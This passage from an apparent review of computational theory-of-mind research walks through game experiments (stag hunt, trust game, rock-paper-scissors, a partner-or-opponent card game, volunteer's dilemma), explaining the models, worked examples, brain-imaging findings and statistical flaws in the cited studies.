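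The patients with medial prefrontal damage earned as much as the others, and the estimates of κ were about the same in all three groups. But these patients took about a quarter of a second longer per choice than the healthy participants. Hsieh and colleagues fitted a model in which a player accumulates evidence for one option until it reaches a threshold, and found a higher threshold in the patients than in the healthy participants. They conclude that people can reason about an opponent's beliefs without an intact medial prefrontal cortex, but decide more cautiously.

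The conclusion depends on how well the influence model describes the players, and its lead over its rivals was narrow. On a measure of fit where lower is better, it averaged 306.3, against 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. A one-point gap is almost no evidence about an individual, although it can add up over 122 people. Fictitious play fitted the patients with damage elsewhere slightly better. A player who repeated what had worked would therefore have looked much like one who was thinking about the employer's beliefs. The researchers' reading does have some support, because people with a higher κ earned more (a correlation of 0.52) and the patients reported trying to influence their opponent about as often as the others did. The damage was at least two years old, so other regions may have taken over the damaged area's role. About half of the patients had damage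 on one side only, but leaving them out did not change the results.

### The stag hunt and the infinite regress

Second-order beliefs are just as useful to players who want to cooperate. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together. Either can catch a rabbit alone, but it is worth less. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt rabbits. The first gives both hunters more, but the second is safer because a rabbit hunter doesn't depend on anybody else.

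Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, put the hunters in a maze, where they approach their prey one step at a time. Each hunter needs to know how good it is to be in a given joint state, meaning a combination of both hunters' positions. For a single hunter, the value of a state is the reward there plus the rewards he can expect from his later moves:

v = ℓ + ℓP + ℓP² + ℓP³ + …

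Here ℓ lists the reward in each state, and P gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. With two hunters, P has to include the other hunter's moves. Suppose one hunter stands beside the stag and the other is ten steps away. The value of this state to the first hunter depends on whether her partner will come, which depends on its value to him. That in turn depends on whether she will wait, which depends on its value to her. Neither value can be calculated first, and the chain of "I think that you think" has no natural end.

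Yoshida and colleagues cut the chain by capping recursion depth, the number of such steps an agent reasons through. A first-order hunter ignores the other hunter's goals and treats him as moving at random. A second-order hunter assumes that her partner is first-order, a third-order hunter assumes that his partner is second-order, and so on. Each order's values can then be calculated from those of the order below. The best reply to a partner of order k is to play at order k + 1, so a hunter also has to infer her partner's order from his moves, which she does by Bayes' rule, up to the cap. She cannot represent a partner who reasons beyond the cap, so such a partner could deceive her.

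In simulations, first-order hunters chased rabbits and higher-order hunters converged on the stag, partly because hunters in the maze can see each other's approach and respond to it. A first-order hunter values the stag if the other hunter is close to it. A second-order hunter who knows this has a reason to go and stand by the stag, because her being there makes it attractive to him. This would not work if the hunters had to choose once, at the same moment, because a hunter who expected her partner to hunt rabbits would hunt rabbits too.

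The researchers then had six people play 40 rounds each with a computer partner in a maze containing two rabbits and a stag that ran away. A rabbit earned its captor ten points, a stag earned both hunters twenty, and every move cost a point. The computer alternated between a first-order strategy, which went for a rabbit unless both hunters were close to the stag, and a fifth-order one, which chased the stag even with a rabbit nearby. Models in which players inferred the computer's order and adjusted to it explained their choices better than models in which players kept to one order. In one example, the player correctly identified each strategy and stayed one step above it.

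The most probable cap on the players' estimates was five, but the experiment gave them no reason to go higher, since the computer never played above the fifth order. Yoshida and colleagues found that the values in their simplified hunt hardly changed from the fourth order upwards, so behaviour there is weak evidence of exactly how deeply a player reasons. They also estimated the cap from the combined data of all six people.

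In a later study, Yoshida, Seymour and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, scanned people during the hunt. As *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* describes, the researchers did not tell participants that they were playing with a computer, whose depth changed from time to time. They used each player's choices to estimate, at every point in the game, how probable the player thought each possible depth was. From these probabilities they took two quantities. One was the most probable depth, and the other was the player's uncertainty, measured by the entropy:

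H = −Σ P(depth) × log P(depth)

A player who thinks two depths are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69, while one who is 90% sure of one of them has an entropy of 0.33. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, followed the partner's estimated depth, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the uncertainty. If medial prefrontal activity reflects how unsure people are about an opponent, it is perhaps less surprising that Hsieh and colleagues' patients slowed down and changed in how cautious they were, but kept their strategy. This link is speculative, because the two experiments involved different games and different parts of a large region.

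A more basic difficulty is that people can hunt the same way without reasoning about each other at all. Yoshida and colleagues show that a hunter who values the other's reward can behave exactly like one who reasons deeply about her partner. She hunts the stag because she values the outcome, without considering what her partner believes. Choices that settle into cooperation can therefore reflect either deep reasoning or generous preferences. In their experiment, players changed their behaviour when the computer changed its strategy, which favours deep reasoning because a fixed preference does not explain the change.

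### Depth of thought in the trust game

In the repeated trust game, an investor receives $20 each round and sends any part of it to a trustee. The money triples on the way, and the trustee returns as much of it as he likes. Both do well if she sends a lot and he returns a good share, but he can always keep everything. Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, analysed 195 pairs of real people who had played ten rounds together. Some pairs met before the game, and the others never met.

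The researchers' model gives each player a dislike of coming out ahead:

utility = own money − g × (amount by which own money exceeds the other's)

The second term is zero for a player who is behind. Each player knows her own g but has to infer her partner's from his choices, and she plans for the current round and the next one. She also has a level of recursion, which Xiang and colleagues count from zero. A level 0 investor learns about her partner without simulating how he thinks. A level 1 investor simulates a level 0 trustee, and a level 2 investor simulates a level 1 trustee, who is himself simulating her. For each pair, the researchers looked for the levels and values of g that made the ten rounds of choices most probable.

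The researchers classed 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level 0 investors opened with low offers and kept them low. Level 1 and level 2 investors opened with high offers and kept them high, but level 2 investors cut theirs towards the end, when they had less future cooperation to lose. Level 1 and level 2 investors earned about the same, and both earned considerably more than level 0 investors.

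Ten choices give limited evidence of an investor's depth of thought. The model allows five actions per round, so random guessing gives each actual choice a probability of 0.20. The fitted model's average log likelihood of −11.92 over ten rounds corresponds to a typical probability of 0.30 per choice. This is well above chance across 195 people, but it leaves most of each investor's behaviour unexplained, and a few of the individual depth-of-thought labels are bound to be wrong. A reinforcement learning model did worse, fitting best when its players learned nothing and chose at random.

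The model produces two kinds of prediction error for the investor. Suppose she sends $14, or 70% of her money, and believes the trustee expected 50%. Her second-order error is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and her brain could compute it before he responds. The $14 then triples to $42. If she expects him to return half and he returns a third, her first-order error is 0.33 − 0.50 = −0.17.

When a repayment appeared, activity in the striatum differed between large and small first-order errors in level 0 investors, but Xiang and colleagues did not detect this difference in the other two groups. In level 2 investors, part of the striatum instead responded to second-order errors when they submitted an offer. The researchers suggest that these investors take an unexpectedly generous offer as a sign of future reward, because it should please the trustee and bring in more money later. The right TPJ also responded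 more strongly in level 2 investors than in level 0 investors when repayments differed from what they expected.

The level 0 group was more than twice as large as either of the others, which made a response easier to detect, so failing to find one in the other groups is weak evidence that it was absent. Direct comparisons between groups are more convincing. The response to first-order errors was stronger at level 0 than at level 1, and the response to second-order errors was stronger at level 2 than at level 0. Both differences held up only in an analysis limited to a small brain region chosen for the purpose.

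Investors' estimated depth also seemed to vary with their partner. In 55 pairs, the trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships. Investors in these pairs had lower estimated depth than those who played anonymously with healthy trustees, although they did not know about the diagnosis. Xiang and colleagues see the investor as a kind of sensor for the trustee. But investors paired with 38 healthy trustees of similarly low socioeconomic status showed much the same difference from the anonymous group. The researchers had matched investors in both of these groups to their trustees' socioeconomic status, while the anonymous group consisted of students from Caltech and Baylor College of Medicine. The typical level 0 investor also made a low opening offer, before the trustee had done anything. At least some of the difference in depth may therefore come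 from the investors.

### Returning what the other person expected

So far, second-order beliefs have helped players predict each other. They can also supply a motive. A trustee may return money because he thinks the investor is counting on it and would feel guilty about letting her down. Economists call this guilt aversion, and a simple version of it is

utility = money kept − θ × (amount by which the repayment falls short of what he thinks she expected)

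where the second term is zero if he returns at least that much. Keeping one more dollar gains him a dollar and, once he is below her supposed expectation, costs him θ. If θ is greater than 1, he returns exactly what he thinks she expected. If it is less than 1, he keeps everything.

Xiang and colleagues also call their parameter g "guilt", but they mean a dislike of unequal shares, regardless of what anyone expected. The two motives can lead to different repayments. Suppose the investor sends all $20 and the trustee receives $60. If he strongly dislikes coming out ahead, he returns $30, which leaves them equal. If he is guilt-averse and thinks she expected only $20, he returns $20. If he thinks she expected $35, he returns $35 and ends up with less than she does. An observer who sees a single repayment of $30 can't tell which motive produced it. The observer would need to know how much the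 trustee thought the investor expected, and preferably see what he returns when he thinks she expects other amounts.

Chang and colleagues tested guilt aversion in 2011 by asking trustees how much they thought their partners expected back and scanning them while they decided how much to return. Trustees tended to return about the amount they thought was expected. When they did, the insula, the TPJ and parts of the frontal lobe were more active. When they returned less than that, the vmPFC, the dmPFC and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, were more active.

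Beliefs and repayments may also match because trustees' choices shape their beliefs. A trustee who has already decided to be generous may assume that people expect generosity, and one who plans to keep the money may convince himself that nobody expected any back. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change what a trustee believes, for example by telling him what his partner predicted, and check whether his repayment changes.

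### Are people's levels fixed?

The stag hunt suggests that a person's level of recursion isn't fixed, since players adjusted to the computer they faced. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* with 553 people, who played repeated games of rock-paper-scissors and variants of it. Some played other participants and some played artificial opponents, but the researchers told all of them that their opponents were people. Some participants rated how human each opponent seemed, and their ratings for people and algorithms did not differ.

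Rock-paper-scissors suits the purpose because its three actions can give three levels three different predictions. A game with only two actions cannot do this, so different depths of reasoning often end in the same move. Suppose Anne and Sally have both been playing paper a lot. What Sally does next depends on her level:

| Sally's level | Her reasoning | Her move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She keeps to her habit | Paper |
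| 1 | She expects Anne to keep to paper | Scissors |
| 2 | She expects Anne to answer her paper with scissors | Rock |

Anne starts by thinking the three levels equally likely. Suppose a player makes the move the table gives for their level with probability 0.8 and each of the other moves with probability 0.1. If Sally plays scissors, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is at level 1 from 0.33 to 0.80. The size of this update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the slot-machine experiment, is 0.46. In Buergi and colleagues' model, Anne then predicts Sally's next move by weighting each level by its probability, and plays the best reply. Anne's own maximum level limits which levels she can consider.

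The artificial opponents stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. About 80% of participants adapted to all three levels, and a similar proportion had an estimated maximum of level 3, the highest they needed. Participants won less against more sophisticated opponents and took slightly longer over choices that required more steps. The model explained behaviour better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play or the influence model. This comparison may have favoured the model because the artificial opponents used a simplified version of it, but it also explained behaviour better when people played each other.

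Half of Xiang and colleagues' investors were at level 0, while most people here reached level 3. Choices in the ten-round trust game depend on generosity as well as depth of reasoning, whereas players here had 40 rounds to work out what an unchanging opponent was doing. A level estimated in one game is therefore a poor guide to how deeply the same person will reason in another.

Buergi and colleagues scanned 50 of their participants and repeated the analysis in another 47 people. In both groups, activity in the right TPJ followed how much a player updated her beliefs about the opponent's level, whichever level it was. This suggests a new interpretation of the earlier experiments. Hill and colleagues had linked the right TPJ to second-order beliefs, but a player who begins to use such beliefs has usually just revised her idea of how the opponent thinks, and the activity may reflect that revision.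 The rock-paper-scissors study did not disrupt the TPJ, so its results cannot show which interpretation is correct.

Every estimate of depth also depends on what the researchers assume about level 0, because each higher level is a reply to the one below. If Sally repeats whatever won last time, the whole table above changes, and a move that looked like level 2 may be level 1. Buergi and colleagues compared several candidates for level 0 and found that people mostly expected a simple opponent to repeat the actions she had recently played often. Games between people also showed some signs of learning from rewards.

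In *A new multi-level Theory of Mind model for strategic decision-making scenarios*, Manenti, Khoneiveh and Gläscher (2025) use a model that combines several rules at once, such as repeating one's own last move, copying the other player's, or staying after a win and switching after a loss. The model gives more weight to rules that have recently predicted the opponent's moves and gradually discounts older evidence. Its higher levels then respond to this changing mixture. In simulated games of matching pennies, the model distinguished level 1 players from level 2 players, although the researchers gave it the players' true learning settings for this test. They have not yet reported a test on people.

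Some rules were impossible to separate even in simulation. For the player in matching pennies who wins when the coins differ, "win-stay, lose-switch" and "do the opposite of his last move" always produce the same moves, however long the game goes on. If she wins, the coins differed, so staying gives the opposite of what her opponent just showed. If she loses, the coins matched, so switching also gives the opposite. Since the first rule depends only on her own results and the second only on his moves, an observer cannot even tell whether she is paying attention to him.

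*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) argues that capping the recursion at a finite depth produces unstable beliefs, and that the number of models grows exponentially as players model one another modelling others. When players have seen the same events and know that they all have, the paper's alternative lets them track one another's beliefs efficiently, without a separate model for every "I think that you think".

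However deeply they reason, players in the inspection game know that they are opponents, and players in the stag hunt know that catching the stag together would benefit them both. In other interactions, people often have to learn along the way whether the other person is a partner or an opponent. Philippe, Janet and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others*, model this by running two influence models side by side, one for each case.

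## Telling a partner from an opponent: a card game with hidden switches

Philippe and colleagues gave each of 31 people a black king and a red king and told them to pick the colour that another player was about to pick. Each match earned ten cents. Participants believed that the other player was a person, but it was an algorithm. The experimenters deliberately did not say whether the other player was a partner or an adversary, and participants never saw its winnings. The algorithm alternated between 13 trials of trying to mismatch the participant's card, which made the game matching pennies, and ten of trying to match it, which made it a coordination game. Nothing marked the switches.

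The algorithm recorded what the participant did after each combination of their last two choices and results, and used this record to estimate p, the probability that they would play red next. It played red with probability p when cooperating and 1 − p when competing. If p is 0.8 and the participant does play red 80% of the time, they will match the cooperating algorithm on 68% of trials and the competing one on 32%. Participants do best against the cooperating algorithm by sticking to one card. They can best protect themselves against the competing one by choosing at random, which wins half the time.

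People who choose at random to protect themselves, though, cannot learn from the algorithm's play whether they need that protection. If p is 0.8, someone who knew how the algorithm worked and saw it play red could raise their estimate of the probability that it was cooperating from 0.5 to 0.8. If p is 0.5, the algorithm plays each card equally often in both modes, so seeing its card would not change that estimate.

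Participants won 60% of cooperative trials and 44% of competitive ones. Anyone with a habit does better with an algorithm designed to match it, so this gap does not show that they noticed the switches. Over the whole game they won about 51% of trials, barely above chance. They did no better in late blocks than in early ones, so they probably had not learned the schedule.

Participants' choices did respond to the other player's behaviour. If both have just played red, a partner would normally stay on red to match again, while an opponent has a reason to switch. If the participant played red and the other player black, a partner would switch to red and an opponent would stay on black. A partner-like move on either of the last two trials made participants about five percentage points more likely to stay on their own card, while winning the last trial made them 16 points more likely to stay.

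The article gives two p-values for the effect of a partner-like move on the most recent trial: 0.021 in the text and 0.20 in a figure caption. The text is almost certainly right, because the test statistic printed beside it (χ² = 5.34, one degree of freedom) corresponds to 0.021 and the confidence interval, from one to nine points, excludes zero. But the researchers tested nine such effects without correcting for the number of tests. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The effect of a partner-like move two trials back meets that threshold (p = 0.002), but the effect on the most recent trial does not.

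### Two experts and a controller

The model that best explained these choices contains two "experts", which both run on every trial. Each is an influence model like the employee's in the inspection game and estimates the probability P that the other player will play red. The only difference is that the cooperative expert adds the second-order correction and the competitive one subtracts it. If the participant plays red when the other player didn't expect it, a partner should move towards red and an opponent away from it.

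Suppose both experts start with P at 0.5 and use the same learning rates as in the inspection game, 0.3 for the first-order error and 0.1 for the second-order error. The participant plays red and thinks the other player gave this a probability of 0.5. If the other player also plays red, both errors are 0.5, so the cooperative expert moves P to 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70 and the competitive expert moves it to 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.60.

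A controller then decides how much weight to give each expert. It converts each estimate to V = ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 0.5 and moves away from zero as the expert becomes more certain. Philippe and colleagues call the absolute size of V the expert's reliability. The weight on cooperation is

P(partner) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (|V of cooperative expert| − |V of competitive expert| − δ)))

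where β sets how sharply the controller responds to the difference in reliability, and δ is the participant's bias towards suspecting competition. Finally, the model averages the experts' advice using these weights, and the participant leans towards the card that the other player seems likelier to play. With β = 1 and δ = 0, the example comes out as follows:

| Other player's card | P, cooperative expert | P, competitive expert | Weight on cooperation | Combined P |
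|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (match) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Black (mismatch) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The participant will tend to stay on red after a match and switch to black after a mismatch. This looks the same as "win-stay, lose-switch" over a single trial, and only longer stretches of play can distinguish the two.

The controller favours whichever expert is more certain now, without checking which expert's predictions came true, so "reliability" is a slightly misleading name. In the example, a match pushes the cooperative expert's two corrections in the same direction and the competitive expert's in opposite directions, so the cooperative expert ends up more certain. A match therefore counts as a sign of cooperation almost by construction. In the fitted model, winning the last trial shifted the reliability difference towards cooperation by 1.99, more than three times the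 effect of a partner-like move (0.59). This is a sensible rule of thumb because partners produce more matches, but a lucky streak against an opponent would also shift the difference towards cooperation.

The estimates of δ leaned towards competition on average. Participants whose estimates leaned further towards competition switched cards more unpredictably, as one would expect of people who think they are being exploited.

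### What a probability of 0.98 means

The alternative models included win-stay/lose-switch, reinforcement learning, and a model that learns which card tends to follow a given sequence. They also included Bayesian models of a player who simulates the other's reasoning, and each of the two experts on its own. The two-expert influence model performed best, with a protected exceedance probability of 0.98.

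To calculate this figure, researchers first work out how probable each participant's choices are under each model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. The averaging penalises models that could have fitted almost anything. They then allow for the possibility that different people follow different models, and estimate how common each model is in the population. The exceedance probability (XP) is the probability that a given model is more common than any of the others. The "protected" version also allows for the possibility that all the models are equally common and that one came out ahead by luck:

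protected XP = (1 − b) × XP + b/K

Here K is the number of models and b is the probability that they are equally common. Suppose one of ten models has an exceedance probability of 0.99. If b is 0.5, its protected exceedance probability is only 0.55. For the protected value to reach 0.98 with ten models, b can be at most about 0.02, even if the unprotected value is 1.

So the result is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But a 98% exceedance probability doesn't mean that 98% of participants followed the model, or that the model has a 98% chance of being true. A model that describes 40% of people can have a very high exceedance probability if no rival describes more than 15%. The probability also applies only to the models compared. The researchers dropped three others from the comparison, including fictitious play, because their method could not reliably identify them even in data generated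 by those models.

Two further checks support the mixture. Simulated players with both experts became more likely to stay after a partner-like move, as the participants did, but those with only one expert did not. The two-expert model also beat a version whose weights stayed fixed throughout the game, which suggests that participants' reading of the other player changed from trial to trial.

### Did people play differently with a partner?

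The evidence that people behaved differently in each mode is weaker. In theory, a player who is sure of having a partner should always stay on the same card, while one who is sure of having an opponent should stay half the time. Philippe and colleagues simulated each expert alone and found that the cooperative one stayed with probability 0.521 and the competitive one with 0.508. They take this to show that each expert reproduces its own characteristic behavior, because only the cooperative expert's figure differs significantly from 0.5. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and the difference amounts to about two extra stays in the whole game.

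The simulation probably understates the difference, because the researchers ran the experts against recordings of the algorithm's choices in the real games, which could not change in response to the experts' play. In a real game, a person who keeps playing red teaches a cooperating algorithm to play red too, which makes staying worthwhile.

Participants' own staying did not differ reliably between the actual block types either (p = 0.229). The article gives the estimated difference as 0.03 with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.017, which must be an error because the estimate lies outside the interval. A missing minus sign would explain it, since the middle of the interval is about −0.03. The same passage also lists a χ² of 16.32 with a p-value of 0.84. A χ² that large would give a p-value well below 0.001, so some of the statistics were probably swapped.

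In another analysis in the same article, however, participants' rate of switching differed by 5.4 percentage points depending on the algorithm's mode on the previous trial (p = 0.036). Their response to partner-like moves also depended on that mode (p = 0.001). The two analyses control for different things and concern different trials, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if people adjusted to the hidden mode, the adjustment was small enough to appear in only one analysis.

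The differences are much clearer if one sorts the trials by the fitted model's estimate of whether the participant thought they were cooperating or competing. Participants stayed more on trials that the model classed as cooperative. They were also more willing to stay after an unexpected loss on those trials, which the researchers interpret as a costly signal of willingness to cooperate. The classification comes from a model fitted to the same choices, so its link to staying is partly built in. The researchers' interpretation is appealing, since people do sometimes hold still so that a partner can find them, but it would be more convincing if participants had periodically reported whether they thought they were playing with or against the other person.

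### The scans

While participants were choosing, activity in the ventral striatum and vmPFC rose with the reliability difference, so it was higher when the model favoured cooperation. The analysis controlled for the last result and the last partner-like move, so neither accounts for this effect. It is less clear whether the activity reflects judgements about intentions, because a player who thinks he has a partner also expects to win more often, and both regions commonly respond to expected reward. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the activity in the striatum may reflect anticipation of more wins.

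When the result appeared, activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors however the model had classed the trial. Three other areas tracked them more strongly on trials classed as competitive: the right TPJ, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe) and the intraparietal sulcus (a groove that runs through the parietal lobe just above the TPJ). No area showed the opposite pattern. This comparison left out three participants who, according to the model, read the other player the same way throughout.

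The text's coordinates for the intraparietal sulcus and the right TPJ are less than two millimetres apart, which is less than the thickness of one scan slice. They may therefore be one area with two names, although a figure caption places the sulcus about 13 millimetres away.

The difference disappeared when the researchers sorted trials by the algorithm's actual mode instead of the participant's estimated belief about it, which is consistent with the idea that the signal depends on what people believe about the other player. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the competing algorithm changing cards more often. The right TPJ was also involved in adapting to another player in the rock-paper-scissors study, but there its activity followed changes in beliefs about how deeply an opponent was thinking. In that study, Buergi and colleagues also predicted, from brain activity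 alone, how much people outside the original sample updated those beliefs. That is a harder test than finding a correlation within one group, and a similar test of the card game's results would be useful.

In the scans, the decision values from both experts were associated with activity in the ventral striatum, and a direct comparison found no region more strongly associated with one than the other. The researchers reply that the experts perform the same calculation from different assumptions, so they don't need separate regions. That is fair, but it means that the evidence for two experts comes from behaviour.

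On trials classed as competitive, activity in the vmPFC and striatum at the moment of choice was also more closely coupled with activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, left TPJ and left intraparietal sulcus. The researchers describe this network as largely the same as the one that tracked prediction errors, but the main parietal effects for prediction errors were on the right. They also suggest that the vmPFC and striatum send a signal to the other regions, but coupling alone cannot establish this.

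### An adviser with changing incentives

In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) studied changing intentions without a hidden algorithm. In each of sixteen pairs of men, a player sat facing an adviser. On each trial, the player bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart of the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser had better information, which was right 80% of the time. He held up a blue or green card as a recommendation, which could be honest or not.

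The player gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each mistake. He earned a bonus if he finished above 65 points and a larger one if he finished above 115. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. An adviser who wanted the most money would therefore help at first, then mislead the player to keep him below 50. If the player saw through this and went past 50, the adviser had a reason to help again. The researchers told players, truthfully, that the adviser had incentives of his own and that his intentions might change.

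The best model of the players had three levels. The lowest represents whether the current advice is accurate, the middle one how helpful the adviser tends to be at present, and the highest how quickly that helpfulness is changing, which the researchers call volatility. The updates have the general form

change in belief ∝ (precision of the new information / precision of the current belief) × prediction error

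where precision is a measure of certainty. When a player thinks that the adviser's intentions are changing quickly, he is less certain of his current belief, so he learns more from each surprise. Suppose he gives the advice a 0.9 chance of being right, and it turns out wrong. In simplified form, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers his estimate to 0.81, while a rate of 0.4 lowers it to 0.54. The first response suits an honest adviser who has made a mistake, and the second suits one who has just changed sides. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to use the same rate for both.

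The player then takes a weighted average of the advice and the pie chart, with the advice given a weight of 0.39 on average across players. If the chart gives green a 35% chance, the adviser holds up green, and the player thinks the adviser is right 80% of the time, the player's belief in green is 0.39 × 0.80 + 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.53, just enough to follow the advice. Players also chose more erratically when they thought the adviser's intentions were volatile.

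This model had an exceedance probability above 0.99 among the 12 models, without the protective correction, and an estimated 0.78 chance of describing a randomly chosen player. Diaconescu and colleagues also checked its account of players' beliefs by asking players at eight points in the game whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative. The model's estimates predicted the answers, but those of a standard reinforcement learning model did not.

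When debriefed, four advisers said they had tried to help throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time. Three had set out to confuse the player from the start, and only they earned the largest bonus. The other nine changed sides in line with the incentives. (The paper's discussion instead says that nine had kept to a fixed strategy, which doesn't fit these counts.) Real players may well be steadier than the card algorithm. *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, describes 58 pairs who played freely and settled into lasting patterns of cooperation, competition or a mixture of the two. People used to such partners might reasonably be slow to notice a switch every 10 or 13 trials.

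A control task tested whether these results were specific to intentions. The adviser wore a blindfold and drew his recommendation from one of six decks of cards, which were right either 80% or 20% of the time. The three-level model of learning again fit best, so people seem to track volatility whether or not anyone intends it. Players gave the blind advice less weight (0.28) and bet correctly 64% of the time, compared with 73% when the adviser could see. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice when someone means to give it. The decks may instead have been harder to use. A deck that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right, but only if the player remembers which is which and bets against the usually wrong one. Advisers who could see were right 74% of the time, so trusting them worked quite well.

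Philippe and colleagues tried a model like the three-level one on the card game, but it was one of the three they dropped, so their result is not evidence that the two experts would beat it. The card-game model does not estimate how often the other player changes sides, so a run of switches cannot make it more sensitive to the next one. The adviser model leaves out what the adviser thinks the player believes, although an adviser who plans to mislead has to consider whether the player still trusts him. Diaconescu and colleagues propose adding this kind of recursion, particularly for the nine advisers who changed sides.

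## Inferring the intentions of a whole group: volunteer's dilemma games

In the games so far, each player had to model only one other person. In a group of five, a player needs four models, one for each of the others. If she also models what each of them thinks about everyone else in the group, herself included, she needs another 16, and one more step of "I think that you think" adds 64. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that inverse planning fails to scale to many agents because of this exponential growth.

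Inferring a group's intentions is even harder when its members act anonymously, as in a secret ballot. If a player distinguishes ten degrees of willingness to help, four people have 10,000 possible combinations. If she learns only that three of them helped, she has evidence about the combination but not about any one person. Khalvati, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling other minds*, propose that people avoid this problem by modelling the mind of an average group member.

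### Why contribute at all?

In a volunteer's dilemma, a few people have to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit, as with guard duty or blood donation. Khalvati and colleagues had 29 students at the University of Parma play 12 games of 15 rounds each, in groups of five. In every round, each player received one monetary unit and either kept it or contributed it. If enough players contributed, everyone received two units, including those who had kept theirs. Some games required two contributions and others four, and players always knew how many were required. After each round they saw how many people had contributed, but not who.

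Participants believed that the other players were people in other rooms, but an algorithm made all of those players' choices. The researchers based it on human choices in an earlier experiment, and it responded to what the participant did. If another player would otherwise have had a 50% chance of contributing in the next round, a contribution from the participant raised that chance by four to nine percentage points.

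Participants contributed in 33% of rounds when the group needed two contributions and in 55% when it needed four. Groups reached the threshold of two 87% of the time and the threshold of four 36% of the time. When four were needed, the contribution rate fell from 60% in the first five rounds to 49% in the last five. When two were needed, the article reports that the rate did not change significantly (53% to 50%), but these figures cannot be right if the overall rate was 33%, because the rate in the middle five rounds would have to be negative.

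A player who thinks only about the current round has no financial reason to contribute. Her contribution changes the outcome only if the others are exactly one short of the threshold. In that case she pays one unit and gains two, and otherwise she wastes her unit, so she gains on average only if the chance of that case is above one half. Suppose the group needs two contributions and the four others all contribute with the same probability. The chance that exactly one of them contributes is highest when that probability is 0.25, where it is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ = 0.42. The highest chance of being exactly one short is also 0.42 when the group needs four contributions.

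### A belief about the average member

In Khalvati and colleagues' model, the player keeps a single belief about θ, the probability that an average member contributes. The belief is a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), in which α works like a count of contributions and β like a count of refusals:

P(θ) ∝ θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is a flat prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely. If a player starts with this prior and three of the four others contribute in the first round, she adds three to α and one to β. Her belief is then Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 2/3.

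Suppose the group needs two contributions. Hers will be decisive in the next round if exactly one of the four others contributes. If she takes the mean as certain, the chance of this is 4 × 2/3 × (1/3)³ = 0.10. If she uses her whole belief, she averages over all the values that θ might have:

P(exactly one) = ∫ 4θ(1 − θ)³ P(θ) dθ = 0.13

The second figure is higher because one round is not much evidence, and the group may be less willing than it looked. With either figure, she would lose on average by contributing in that round. Even at 0.13, the average loss is 0.74 units.

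This example simplifies the model, which also counts the player's own choice. If she contributed in the first round, her belief becomes Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71. If she kept her money, it becomes Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. The model counts her own choice because it assumes that the others form their beliefs in the same way as she does, so when they see her contribution in the total, they become more willing to contribute.

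### Contributing to encourage the others

The model treats the game as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the group's willingness to contribute. It works backwards from the last round to find the choice that earns the most over the whole game, taking into account how each contribution affects the other players.

Suppose the group needs two contributions and each of the others contributes with probability 0.40. Contributing now lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.31 units, after allowing for the chance that her contribution is decisive. If it raises the others' probability to 0.45, the chance that at least two of them contribute rises from 0.52 to 0.61, which adds 0.17 units to her expected payoff per round. She makes up the loss if the effect lasts two rounds. If the others already contribute with probability 0.80, the same five-point increase hardly changes the group's chances, and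 the effect would have to last more than 30 rounds to make up the loss.

When a group needs two contributions, the best choice under the model is therefore to keep the money if the group is already very cooperative or so uncooperative that encouragement would not help. When it needs four, keeping the money is best only if the group is too uncooperative to encourage, because a player who keeps her money is relying on all four of the others to contribute.

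A player who plans like this should stop contributing in the last round, when there are no later rounds to influence. Participants kept contributing, and the model fitted their choices better when its planning horizon was set to 50 rounds, longer than the actual game. Khalvati and colleagues suggest that people are used to groups they will meet again, and that a long horizon saves them from working out a new plan for every round. Participants might instead have cared about the other players' rewards. The researchers tried to account for this by increasing the value of the group reward in the model, but the fit did not improve.

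The fitted beliefs are also much firmer than the flat prior in the example. For most participants, α and β started at an average between 40 and 120, and each round adds only five observations, so one contribution changes the group's expected willingness by only about 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. If the model is right, participants thought they had much less immediate influence on the others than the algorithm gave them, and they contributed because they expected small effects to add up over a long time.

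### How well the model predicts people

The researchers compared their model with two others. One used reinforcement learning, and the other predicted each choice from the player's last choice and the number of others who contributed. The table shows how many choices each model predicted correctly, first when fitted to all of a person's games, and then when fitted to 11 games and tested on the remaining one.

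| Model | Fitted games | Left-out game |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, with planning | 84% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79% | 73% |
| Last choices only | 78% | 47% |

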